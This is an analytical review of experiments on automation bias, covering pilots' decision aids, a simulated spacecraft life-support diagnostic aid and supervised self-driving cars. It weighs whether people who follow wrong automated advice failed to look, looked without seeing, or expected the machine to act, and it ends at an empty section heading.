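The students with the aid more likely failed to look at the gauge, or looked too briefly to register the reading, than saw it and discounted it. They may also have pressed the button before they finished checking. All of them correctly recalled afterwards that the instruments were accurate, and it is hard to see why someone would trust an aid they knew to be fallible over a gauge they knew to be right.

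On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but their average estimate for each was about 82%. If overtrust means believing that a system is better than it is, most of these errors happened without it. People can fail to check an aid even when they think it is wrong nearly one time in five.

Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" did make more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and around 0.6 for commissions. They answered the questionnaire after the task, so some of them may have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing. The aid didn't help students do better at the joystick task, just as there was no such trade-off in the engine-gauge experiments.

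Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. However, students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. Subtracting the published averages shows where the difference came from:

88 events the aid handled correctly: 83.03 − 71.85 = 11.18 more correct responses with the aid

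12 events it got wrong or missed: 5.64 − 11.83 = 6.19 fewer correct responses with the aid

overall: 11.18 − 6.19 = 4.99 more correct responses with the aid

Relying on the aid was thus reasonable if all events mattered equally, but not if the 12 failures included an engine fire. The students could have done better by checking, but they had to follow a target at the same time, and we don't know how much checking would have hurt their tracking. Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard of adequate monitoring applies here too. The experiment shows that the aid made people less likely to catch the events it missed, but without such a standard it doesn't show that they monitored less than they should have.

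### A second person, a prompt and a sense of responsibility

If people follow bad advice because they forget to check it, a reminder should help. Skitka and her colleagues tested this with 144 students in the same simulation. Half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Some worked alone and others in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. During training, the experimenters told some students that they could verify instructions and others that they must. The students whom Skitka warned about both kinds of error formed a third group, which also had to verify.

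The prompt made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Students who had to verify averaged 3.31 commission errors out of 6, not reliably fewer than the 3.84 made by students for whom verifying was optional. Only the warning reduced errors, and it reduced only commission errors.

The "Verify" prompt didn't help, which is some evidence against the idea that people simply forget to check. Students may have soon ignored it because it appeared with every instruction, including the great majority that were correct, and so gave no clue about which ones were wrong. They may also have looked too briefly for the check to be useful. Without eye tracking, we can't distinguish a student who ignored the prompt from one who looked at the gauge and missed what it showed.

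The warning's success is ambiguous too, because it may have made students check more or made them more reluctant to follow any instruction. In signal detection terms, greater reluctance would be a change of response criterion, and it should also have led them to reject some correct instructions. Comparing how many correct instructions each group rejected would help to separate these explanations. Either way, the result qualifies the statement in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The warning didn't prevent the bias, but it did cut commission errors by about a third.

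The second person didn't help at all, but the experimenters had given each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to solve during the flights, so they were testing the effect of a second busy person. Skitka also mentions social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. A parallel simulator study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

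Another possible reason is that both pilots look less at the same instrument when the autopilot is on. Jarvis tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews, with the autopilot on and off. With it on, the flying pilot's average time looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, fell from about 213 seconds to 48. The monitoring pilot's time fell from about 59 seconds to 40, and both pilots looked more at the navigation display. It is sensible for the flying pilot to check the attitude indicator less when no longer keeping the aircraft level by hand, but the monitoring pilot did not compensate by checking it more. If the autopilot let the aircraft tip, both pilots might be looking at the navigation display.

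The evidence for accountability is mixed, but better than the evidence for prompts or partners. Mosier and colleagues told some of their professional pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, imposed accountability did reduce errors among students earning course credit. The results may differ because professional pilots already feel about as responsible as an experimenter can make them.

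The pilots' result links checking with fewer errors, as the inattention account predicts. But the researchers ran this analysis after the fact, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and know their aircraft better. The student experiment is stronger evidence about cause. If making people accountable reduces their errors, they could have avoided some of those errors, so poor eyesight or missing knowledge didn't cause them. The extra effort didn't necessarily go into looking, however. A student who expects to explain a decision may look at the gauges more often, but may also think harder about a reading they would have seen anyway.

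## Spacecraft life support: operators who checked everything and still followed wrong advice

AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, hides every reading until the person using it asks for it. This helps experimenters tell whether someone looked at more information or thought harder about it. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have used the simulation to study how thoroughly people check an automated diagnosis and what they do when the diagnosis is wrong.

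The simulated system automatically keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a part fails. A valve might leak, or a sensor might give false readings. A red alarm then comes on, and the operator has to work out what has failed and order the right repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute. If the operator chose the wrong one, the alarm stays red, so they soon learn of the mistake.

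An aid displays a diagnosis with the alarm. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes, but has to click on each one to see it, and each disappears after 10 seconds. Meanwhile, the operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

### Scoring a check

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, determined in advance which checks an operator needed to verify each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and moderately complex ones required three or four. The most complex required two readings and two interventions, because the operator had to adjust the system and watch the effect to tell two possible faults apart. The score was the proportion of these steps that the operator completed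 between the alarm and the repair order. An operator who opened three of four necessary readings in that period would score 75%, while one who opened all four only after ordering the repair would score zero.

This score supplies the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for, and a full score counts as adequate monitoring. The alarm determines when the operator should look, so the only remaining question is what to look at. The experimenters also told all the operators that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. An operator who skipped a necessary reading was therefore ignoring an explicit instruction, not just falling short of a researcher's idea of diligence.

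The score doesn't show that a full check was always worth the effort. After a dozen correct diagnoses, an operator with two other jobs might sensibly skip a reading. The score is also based on clicks rather than gaze, so a reading counts as checked even if the operator opened it and then spent the next few seconds looking for the icon. This is less likely with a reading that operators have to open than with a gauge that is always on display, but the click log can't rule it out.

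### Mostly incomplete checks

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported on 23 engineering students who worked with a diagnostic aid for 100 minutes. The aid diagnosed 11 faults correctly, failed to report two, and misdiagnosed the last one. For that last fault, 17 of the 23 students (74%) ordered the wrong repair. About 80% of those 17 had not opened everything they needed to check the diagnosis, but the rest had.

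The students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had already been checking less before it appeared. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, they opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later caught the error opened 89%. The wrong diagnosis can't have caused this difference, which came first, but the link between checking less and following the diagnosis is still a correlation. A student with a shaky grasp of valves and flow rates would get little out of the readings, and so might open fewer of them and misinterpret the ones they did open.

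Manzey and colleagues report that a companion experiment from the same year produced a much lower error rate of 21%, and that people in both experiments generally erred after failing to verify the diagnosis properly. Because one laboratory using one simulation found rates of both 21% and 74%, there is no typical rate of commission errors to quote. The explanation still seemed consistent, since most people who followed bad advice had not checked it properly, as the attentional theory predicts, and the few who had could be taken for a minor exception.

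### Eleven complete checks out of 18

The first of two experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012 made the exception harder to dismiss. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand, tested their knowledge, and randomly assigned them to four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout. The second group's aid gave a diagnosis, the third's also listed the steps for dealing with the fault, and the fourth's carried out those steps once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis. Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one.

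Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. There were six, seven and five of them in the three groups, so it made no detectable difference how much of the work the aid did. Without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly. If the people with an aid had gone wrong at the same rate as those without, there would have been about three errors:

42 × 1/14 = 3

The other 15 or so are errors that people would probably not have made if the aid had given no advice. Fourteen people are too few to estimate the unaided rate precisely, but trained students could clearly diagnose the fault.

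Of the 18 people who ordered the wrong repair, seven had skipped at least one necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to expose the error. On average, the 18 had not completed a significantly smaller share of the necessary checks than the people who caught the mistake.

The operators in this experiment were generally diligent. They completed 93.5% of the necessary steps while the aid was working correctly, and this share did not decline over two hours. They saved effort by dropping readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues saw this as an improvement in strategy, since it reduced the work without making the check less conclusive.

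The exception was that people checked less thoroughly when faults took more work to verify. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for moderately complex ones and 91.1% for the most complex. Most of the shortfall on the most complex faults came from the group whose aid carried out the repairs. These people usually opened the readings but left out the interventions. They never had to operate the controls after a diagnosis, so perhaps they had stopped thinking of the controls as part of their job. Effort did affect checking, but the effect was small in this experiment, and it can't explain why the 11 people who did everything required still followed wrong advice.

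The operators who caught the wrong diagnosis differed from those who missed it in how long they spent on each reading they opened. Both groups spent about equally long while the aid was right. When it was wrong, those who caught the mistake slowed down sharply, while the others kept their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues argue from this that the people who erred had not discounted the evidence. Someone who notices that a reading contradicts the diagnosis, and sides with the aid anyway, should need a moment to resolve the conflict, but these people showed no sign of a conflict. It seems more likely that they carried out the checks as they had been trained to, without taking in what they saw.

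That's a clever use of the timing data, but it has gaps. The comparison covers everyone who erred, including people who hadn't opened all the readings, not just the 11. The others may also have looked for longer because they had already caught the mistake, rather than caught it because they looked for longer. And someone who sees a low value but wrongly thinks it fits the diagnosis also has no conflict to resolve, so they wouldn't slow down.

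Manzey and colleagues consider such a misunderstanding unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis. But the training was not quite that good, since in the first block, when everyone worked by hand, the four groups ordered the right repair at the first attempt for between 81% and 87% of faults. The better evidence against misunderstanding is that 13 of 14 unaided people got this particular fault right. Even so, being able to work out a diagnosis from the readings doesn't guarantee being able to tell whether the readings fit a diagnosis already on the screen.

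People can open more information but spend less time looking at it. In *Check the box!*, a study of people selecting job applicants with the help of an AI system, the experimenters told some participants that the system could make errors. In the first task, these participants made an average of 33 clicks on one level of the information, compared with 28 in a control group, but spent 121 seconds there, compared with 234. The times varied so much within each group that these averages are rough, but they are still a reason not to treat a click log as a measure of how carefully someone has read.

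### Asking people what they saw

Manzey and colleagues considered their timing data inconclusive, so they ran a second experiment in which they asked people what they had seen. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in 2010, in *Misuse of automation*. The participants were 88 engineering students who all used the most highly automated aid and had all passed a 45-minute practical test of diagnosing faults by hand.

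The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. As soon as an operator had accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the operator answered questions about what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how those readings related to one another. The last question was included because the faults resembled each other, and often only the relation between two readings could tell them apart. The experimenters had told everyone that the session would last five half-hour blocks, although it actually lasted one or four, so that nobody could anticipate the end and prepare for it.

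The researchers could use the click log and the operators' answers to sort the errors by cause. Operators who had not opened all the necessary readings had checked incompletely. Those who had opened them all but could not report what they showed had looked without seeing. Those who had opened them all and could report the contradiction, but had still accepted the diagnosis, had discounted the evidence.

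Eleven of the 88 operators accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had checked incompletely. Five had opened everything, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings related, although the log showed that he had opened both. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't clearly explain why he had accepted its diagnosis.

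The students therefore rarely discounted readings that contradicted the automated advice, but they had little reason to do so in this simulation. The readings were unambiguous, and hours of training had taught the students what each one meant. Someone relying on a blurred X-ray or a possibly mistaken witness has much better reason to doubt evidence that contradicts a machine.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice: they overlook signs of the error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The first reason applies to ten of these 11 people, but it covers two problems that need different remedies. Requiring operators to open every reading before they can order a repair might have helped the six who checked incompletely, but not the four who had already opened every reading.

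### Did they really look without seeing?

Those four people carry a lot of weight, so it is worth asking what else could have produced their answers.

Bad memory is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out, because the experimenters put the same questions to the 77 people who had rejected the wrong diagnosis, and only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had opened. If recall were unrelated to accepting bad advice, a split as lopsided as four out of five against four out of 77 would occur by chance about once in 5,000 times. The two kinds of lapse were not identical, since leaving a reading off a list differs from giving it the wrong value, but ordinary forgetfulness was clearly uncommon.

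Hindsight is a more serious rival explanation. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey themselves suggest that people may remember evidence that justifies what they have done, as the pilots may have who recalled signs of an engine fire that never happened. Memories from the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis can't test this. They had no contrary reading to explain away, so their memories should be accurate whether or not hindsight distorts the memories of those who accepted it. The simulation stopped before the wrong repair could fail, so the operators had not yet learned of their mistake, which counts somewhat against hindsight. But people can adjust a memory to fit a decision without knowing that the decision was bad.

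All three false reports of nitrogen flow described it as normal, which is what an operator would have found if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. As with the pilots' false memories, the operators may have filled in a value they never took in, misread it because they expected it to be normal, or read it correctly and misremembered it later. The questionnaire cannot distinguish these explanations, and only the first is clearly a case of inattention. An operator who was paying quite close attention could still misread the flow because of a strong expectation. In that case, the aid's diagnosis would have contributed to the error by creating the expectation, not just by making the operator less attentive.

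Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, may also be a problem. The decisive fact may be a relation between two readings, but each reading disappears after 10 seconds. A slow operator therefore has to remember one while opening the next, and has to record a carbon dioxide level in between. The man who could not recall how two readings related may have taken in each of them but never connected them. A display that kept both readings on the screen might have solved this, so it would be misleading to call it "looking without seeing".

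Manzey and colleagues are probably right that most of these operators never registered the contradiction. Two pieces of evidence support this, and they have different weaknesses. The timing data in the first experiment rely on an interpretation of pauses, while the answers in the second rely on the operators' memory. A person who consciously overruled a reading should also be able to remember it a few moments later, as the one operator who clearly discounted a reading did. The researchers' further claim, that the operators missed the contradiction because they had withdrawn their attention, is less certain, because an expectation strong enough to change what someone sees would produce the same timing data and answers.

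Mumaw and Billman describe a method of interrupting pilots to ask for a reading. It would help here if the interruption came after the operator had opened the last necessary reading but before the decision. An operator who already reported a normal nitrogen flow at that point could not be doing so in hindsight.

### Counting the causes

The table shows how many errors in three of the experiments followed incomplete checks and how many followed complete ones. Bahner and colleagues reported percentages, so their counts are approximate.

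| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | After an incomplete check | After a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues, 2008 | 17 of 23 | 13 or 14 | 3 or 4 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

Adding up the two experiments from 2012 gives:

incomplete checks: 7 + 6 = 13

complete checks: 11 + 5 = 16

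Across the two experiments, 16 of 29 commission errors (55%) came from people who had monitored adequately. This refutes the idea that commission errors always come from a failure to look, but 55% is not a reliable estimate of the share made by people who checked properly. With only 29 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 72%. The experiments also differed in an important way, because half the people in the second had already seen the aid fail. If the 2008 experiment is included, 19 or 20 of 46 errors followed a complete check, which is less than half.

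The sum also leaves out everyone who made no error, so it can't be used to work out how risky an incomplete check is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 of the 88 people in the second experiment checked everything and eight did not. Five errors among the 80 would be a rate of 6%, and six errors among the eight would be 75%. People who skipped a reading would then be far more likely to err, even though nearly half the errors came from people who had checked everything. Complete checks could therefore prevent most errors even if many of the remaining errors follow complete checks.

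Nobody seems to have repeated the second experiment with enough people to make these figures more certain. The closest related evidence comes from Wickens and colleagues, who also had people control the environment of a simulated enclosed space. After several rounds of perfect help, the aid either disappeared without warning or gave wrong advice. People whose aid disappeared were slower and somewhat less accurate in their diagnoses, so they had lost some of their readiness to do the job alone, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. This fits the finding that 13 of 14 unaided operators in Berlin could diagnose the fault. We can't tell from the Wickens study whether people given wrong advice failed to check it, failed to take in what they saw, or took it in and overruled it.

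Later writers have nonetheless treated the Berlin result as established. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of medical software, mentions looking without seeing as a complication for attempts to reduce errors by getting people to verify more. The concern is reasonable, but the Berlin evidence for it is weak, consisting of four people's answers to a questionnaire and how fast some others clicked.

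### What people learn from a failure

The second experiment also tested whether seeing the aid fail made operators less likely to follow its wrong advice later. Half of the 88 operators received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, before the run of correct ones. When the aid went wrong at the end, two of these 44 people (4.5%) accepted its diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had never seen it fail. Everyone had heard the same warning that the aid was imperfect, so the difference came from seeing it fail rather than from the warning.

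| Earlier wrong diagnosis | Errors after 5 correct diagnoses | Errors after 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

More correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors, so the results do not support the part of the 2010 model that implies they should. In that model, every success without a check strengthens the habit of not checking. Among people who had never seen a failure, errors were more frequent after five correct diagnoses than after 20, but the numbers are too small to draw any conclusion from this reversal. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a couple of hours in a laboratory is a poor substitute for months with a real system.

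Among people who worked through all four blocks, those who had met an early failure trusted the aid much less at first than those who had seen none. Their trust gradually recovered while the aid worked correctly, but it never reached the other group's level. They did not check less as their trust recovered. On average, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% in the other group. People can evidently regain trust in a system and keep checking it, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which trust directly determines how much attention they pay.

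It isn't certain that the additional checking prevented the errors. The difference in checking was only five percentage points, while the error rate was more than four times lower, although a single skipped reading can be the one that mattered. Operators who had met a failure may also have read each value with more suspicion, because they had either practised overruling the aid or learned from a red light that stayed on that they should have overruled it. The click log would be the same for someone who opened four readings out of habit and someone who opened them half expecting a mistake.

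What people learn also depends on the kind of failure. During training, Bahner and colleagues exposed about half of their students to two faults that the aid failed to report. In the test that followed, these students opened about 19 readings a minute while no alarm was on, compared with 14 among students who had only heard that failures were possible. When the aid first failed to report a fault in the test, 18% of the exposed students missed it, compared with 80% of the others. At the second unreported fault, the rates were 18% and 22%, so the others seem to have learned much the same lesson from a single failure during the test.

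But the students who had experienced missed alarms checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the rest, and accepted the wrong one about as often. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, people who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system any more closely while the alarm was silent.

If the aid had made people generally inattentive, experiencing either kind of failure should have made them attentive again. The students learned something much narrower, closer to "this alarm can miss things" or "this diagnosis can be wrong". Bahner and colleagues conclude that omission and commission errors are independent phenomena, which contradicts Skitka's view that both are fundamentally problems of vigilance. They also found that students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other. "Independent"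 is too strong, because a study of only 23 students could have missed a moderate connection. But everyone had already received a general warning about errors, and most of the students who had only that warning missed the first unreported fault.

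## Drivers who watched the obstacle and still hit it

Most of the life-support operators who checked everything and still followed wrong advice seem not to have taken in what they saw. A driver supervising an automated car can make a different mistake: seeing and recognising an obstacle, but leaving the car to deal with it.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes drivers who seem to have watched an obstacle and still hit it. The 106 participants were Volvo Cars employees whose jobs did not involve automated driving. On a test track in Sweden, each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and kept a steady distance behind a robot-controlled lead car, mostly at 70 km/h. After about 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around a stationary obstacle in the lane, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car. The driver then had about three seconds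 to steer or brake. Hitting the obstacle was an omission error if the driver's car gave no warning.

### The 76 drivers whose car did not brake

The first experiment's 30 drivers don't count towards the crash rate, because their car braked for the obstacle by itself. The researchers had told them that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole route, but also asked them to supervise it. Without reminders to watch the road, 11 of the 30 looked away for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the balloon car appeared. Only one driver steered before the car started braking. These drivers behaved much as the inattention account predicts.

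In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle, and a dashboard message told drivers to look ahead if they looked away for too long. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their duty to supervise it. The 60 in the third had half an hour of training, usually some days before the drive. The trainers told these drivers that the car could not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer to avoid any obstacles. Half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

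| Experiment | Preparation | Hands on wheel required | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Manual | No | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Training | No | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Third | Training | No | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Training | Yes | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |
| Third | Training | Yes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Total | | | | 21 of 76 (28%) |

The reminders made drivers look at the road much more than in the first experiment, but more than a quarter of them still crashed. The groups did not differ significantly, though with about 15 people in each, only a very large difference would have shown up.

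Drivers in the second experiment had already seen the automation fail. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. In the life-support simulation, people who had seen one wrong diagnosis were much less likely to accept another, but seeing the drift doesn't seem to have protected these drivers in the same way. That may be because the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds if nobody intervened, so a driver who did nothing could reasonably have learned that the car corrects its own mistakes.

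### When they looked and when they acted

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video to time the reactions of the same 76 drivers. The obstacle first came into view from a crest in the road, about 11 seconds before the driver's car would reach it. After about three seconds, the lead car hid it again. The lead car began to swerve 3.5 seconds before the driver's car would reach the obstacle, which became fully visible with 2.5 seconds left.

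All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Even so, the drivers who crashed showed surprise, took hold of the wheel and steered later than those who did not crash. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

Looking away at the last moment therefore did not cause the crashes, but the drivers who crashed had not watched the road as well as the others. Victor and colleagues report that in the third experiment, about six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. A driver who looks away just as the lead car begins to swerve loses part of a very short warning.

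Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants. Earlier in the drive, those who later crashed tended to look at the road less, respond slowly to the reminders, or keep their gaze unusually concentrated on the road ahead. The last pattern is odd if looking at the road keeps drivers safe. A fixed stare might mean that a driver has stopped thinking about what is ahead, although gaze data can't confirm this.

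Some drivers may also have looked at the obstacle without noticing it. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they hadn't noticed it until the lead car moved aside, although the video showed them looking towards it when it first came into view. At that point it was about 200 metres away, and a garbage bag is fairly small. We would need the same figure for the drivers who avoided the obstacle to know whether failing to notice it at first made a crash more likely.

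### What they expected the car to do

Victor and colleagues argue that the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted what the car would do about it. They call this an "automation expectation mismatch". After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Those who crashed averaged 6.2, and those who did not averaged 3.8.

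The interviews support this. One driver had been about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it. Another remembered thinking "no it might handle this". Asked why they had trusted the car, several drivers said it had driven so smoothly, and one pointed out that it had been braking for the lead car all along. In a 2018 analysis of the interviews, summarised by Pipkorn and colleagues, Gustavsson and colleagues found that 95% of those who crashed had expected the automation to act.

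Half an hour of good driving by the car thus seems to have influenced drivers more than a lesson about its limitations. Drivers may also have remembered that the car does not detect "objects on the road" without connecting this to the obstacle ahead, and so still expected it to brake for something the size of a car, as it had just been doing.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers asked about trust after the event. For someone who has just driven into a balloon car, "I trusted the car" is a more comfortable explanation than "I wasn't concentrating". Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may have influenced the drivers' answers.

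High trust was not enough to cause a crash either. Pipkorn and colleagues counted 46 drivers with high trust, and 25 of them avoided the obstacle. None of the 26 with low trust hit it. Three of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised early that they needed to act, so a wrong expectation doesn't seem to explain their crashes.

### How a wrong prediction could delay braking

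The researchers draw on predictive processing, a theory that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2018) apply to driving in *Great expectations*. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect, and people respond to the prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and what the senses actually detect.

A driver following another car on an empty motorway expects to keep the same distance, and so expects the image of the car ahead to stay the same size. If that car brakes, its image grows, which is called looming. The driver can remove the resulting prediction error by accepting that the gap is closing, or by braking so that the image stops growing.

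Some errors carry more weight than others. In fog, for example, a driver relies more on the nearby lane markings than on the faint curve of the road in the distance. The theory calls the certainty of a prediction or signal its precision, and treats weighting by precision as the equivalent of attention. Predictions also improve with experience, so a driver whose car has braked smoothly behind the lead car for half an hour comes to expect it to do so again.

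This driver therefore expects some looming before the car brakes, and isn't surprised by it. A worked example shows how much time that could cost. If a car approaches a stationary object at constant speed, the object's image grows at a rate that depends only on the time left:

growth per second, as a proportion of current size = 1 / seconds to collision

The image is growing at a rate of 50% a second when the collision is two seconds away, and 100% a second when it is one second away. Suppose that people act once this rate is 50 percentage points higher than they expected. A driver who expects no growth acts at 50%, two seconds before the collision. A driver who thinks the car will brake rather late, and so expects growth of up to 40% a second, doesn't act until it reaches 90%:

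1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1 seconds before the collision

At 70 km/h, the first driver has about 39 metres left before the obstacle and the second about 22. Both saw the same thing and applied the same rule, but the second may no longer have room to steer around it. In the track experiments, drivers with low trust typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, and those with high trust 1.1 seconds before. The thresholds in the example were invented to give similar times, so the resemblance is not evidence for the theory.

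Better evidence comes from a 2019 simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, which Pipkorn and colleagues describe. Some drivers used adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for the car ahead, and others used ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed. Both groups had handed over the accelerator, but only the adaptive cruise control users had reason to expect their car to brake. When the car ahead braked and the adaptive system silently failed, they braked later than the drivers with ordinary cruise control.

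Predictive processing is less helpful in explaining why some trusting drivers crashed and others did not. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that those who crashed had stopped predicting the detailed movement of the car ahead and were only following the situation in general. They would then have had to start making detailed predictions again before anything could seem wrong. Another suggestion is that these drivers were slower to gather evidence from looming. Both are possible, but predictive processing can accommodate a wrong expectation, a lapse of attention and a slow response, so it doesn't show which occurred.

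### Not noticing, reacting slowly or waiting for the car

The timing of surprise and steering should differ among the three possibilities. A driver who fails to notice the obstacle should show surprise late or not at all. A driver who reacts slowly should show surprise on time but steer late, whatever they expect of the car. A driver who is waiting for the car to act should also show surprise on time and steer late, but would steer promptly if they knew that the car wouldn't.

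Comparing drivers by trust adds little evidence that they were waiting. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. Among those whose hands were not already on the wheel, the high-trust drivers took hold of it more than a second later. However, everyone who crashed was in the high-trust group, so this difference largely repeats the finding that people who crashed acted late. Among drivers who avoided the obstacle, those with high trust acted only slightly later than those with low trust.

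Comparing the two obstacles in the third experiment tests whether late noticing was the main cause of the crashes, without relying on anyone's memory. Drivers typically showed surprise 8.5 seconds before reaching the balloon car, but only 6.5 seconds before reaching the smaller bag. If late noticing were the main cause, more drivers should have hit the bag, but eight of 30 hit each obstacle, and drivers started steering at about the same time in both cases. They seem to have made little use of the two extra seconds they had to think about the balloon car. The numbers are small, however, and a single person judged the moment of surprise from drivers' faces and movements.

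Late noticing probably played some part. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, although the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The two causes could also combine, because a driver who notices an obstacle late has less time to find out that the car won't brake.

Slow reactions are harder to judge, because nobody tested these drivers on the same obstacle without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compares manual driving with Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Drivers responded later to hazards with the automation and had less time left before a collision, so the delay isn't just due to some people having slow reactions. When researchers later repeated the track event with a more automated car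 that asked the driver to take over beforehand, nobody crashed. Drivers can evidently avoid the obstacle, but a request to take over both draws attention to the road and corrects any belief that the car will cope. The result therefore doesn't show whether the earlier drivers had lacked attention or had overtrusted the car.

A wrong expectation is currently the best explanation for many of the crashes, particularly those of two drivers in the second experiment who said they had decided not to intervene. The evidence does not establish this for all 21. Whether such an expectation is a failure of attention is a separate question.

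### Holding the wheel and knowing the limits

Carmakers often require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, assuming this keeps them ready to act. In the third experiment, nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. Pipkorn and colleagues found no significant difference in when the two groups started to steer. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but holding the wheel didn't prevent crashes. This makes sense if the drivers were waiting for the car to act, since having their hands on the wheel saves time only once they have decided to turn it. Holding the wheel could be more useful if the car suddenly steered the wrong way, because the driver might resist by reflex.

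If wrong expectations cause crashes, telling drivers more about the system should help. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested this for the US road safety regulator in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. They gave 96 drivers training that either described the car's steering assistance accurately or made it sound more or less capable than it was. On public roads, drivers whose training described a more capable system took their hands off the wheel more, regardless of the car's actual abilities. On a test track, however, the training made no difference to how quickly drivers responded to a surprise.

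This is some evidence against the idea that expectations determine responses, but it is not a strong test. The training varied what drivers believed about steering, whereas one of the two surprises was a slow vehicle that suddenly came into view ahead. Several drivers, including some from every training group, did not brake for it and let the adaptive cruise control slow the car. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because such systems are built to slow down behind moving vehicles. The Volvo drivers may have reasoned the same way about an obstacle their car could not handle.

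### Two fatal crashes in 2024

Evidence from real roads is less clear. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which lets them take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

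In San Antonio, the driver had been looking mainly at the navigation screen, and his last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The car's monitoring system still classed him as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, because even a glance that short reset its timer. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The monitoring system couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held between the driver's eyes and the road. A record of "eyes on the road" would have been misleading in both cases, and neither crash is a clear example of a driver who watched an obstacle and waited for the car to brake.

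The investigation shows how a driver could come to expect too much of the car. Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, because braking for a misidentified sign or bridge could be dangerous. Below that speed, it could slow down for them, but the owner's manual didn't mention the difference. A driver whose car had often stopped behind queues in slow traffic would have had good reason to expect the same on a motorway, where a separate emergency braking system was also unlikely to react.

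### What a test track can show

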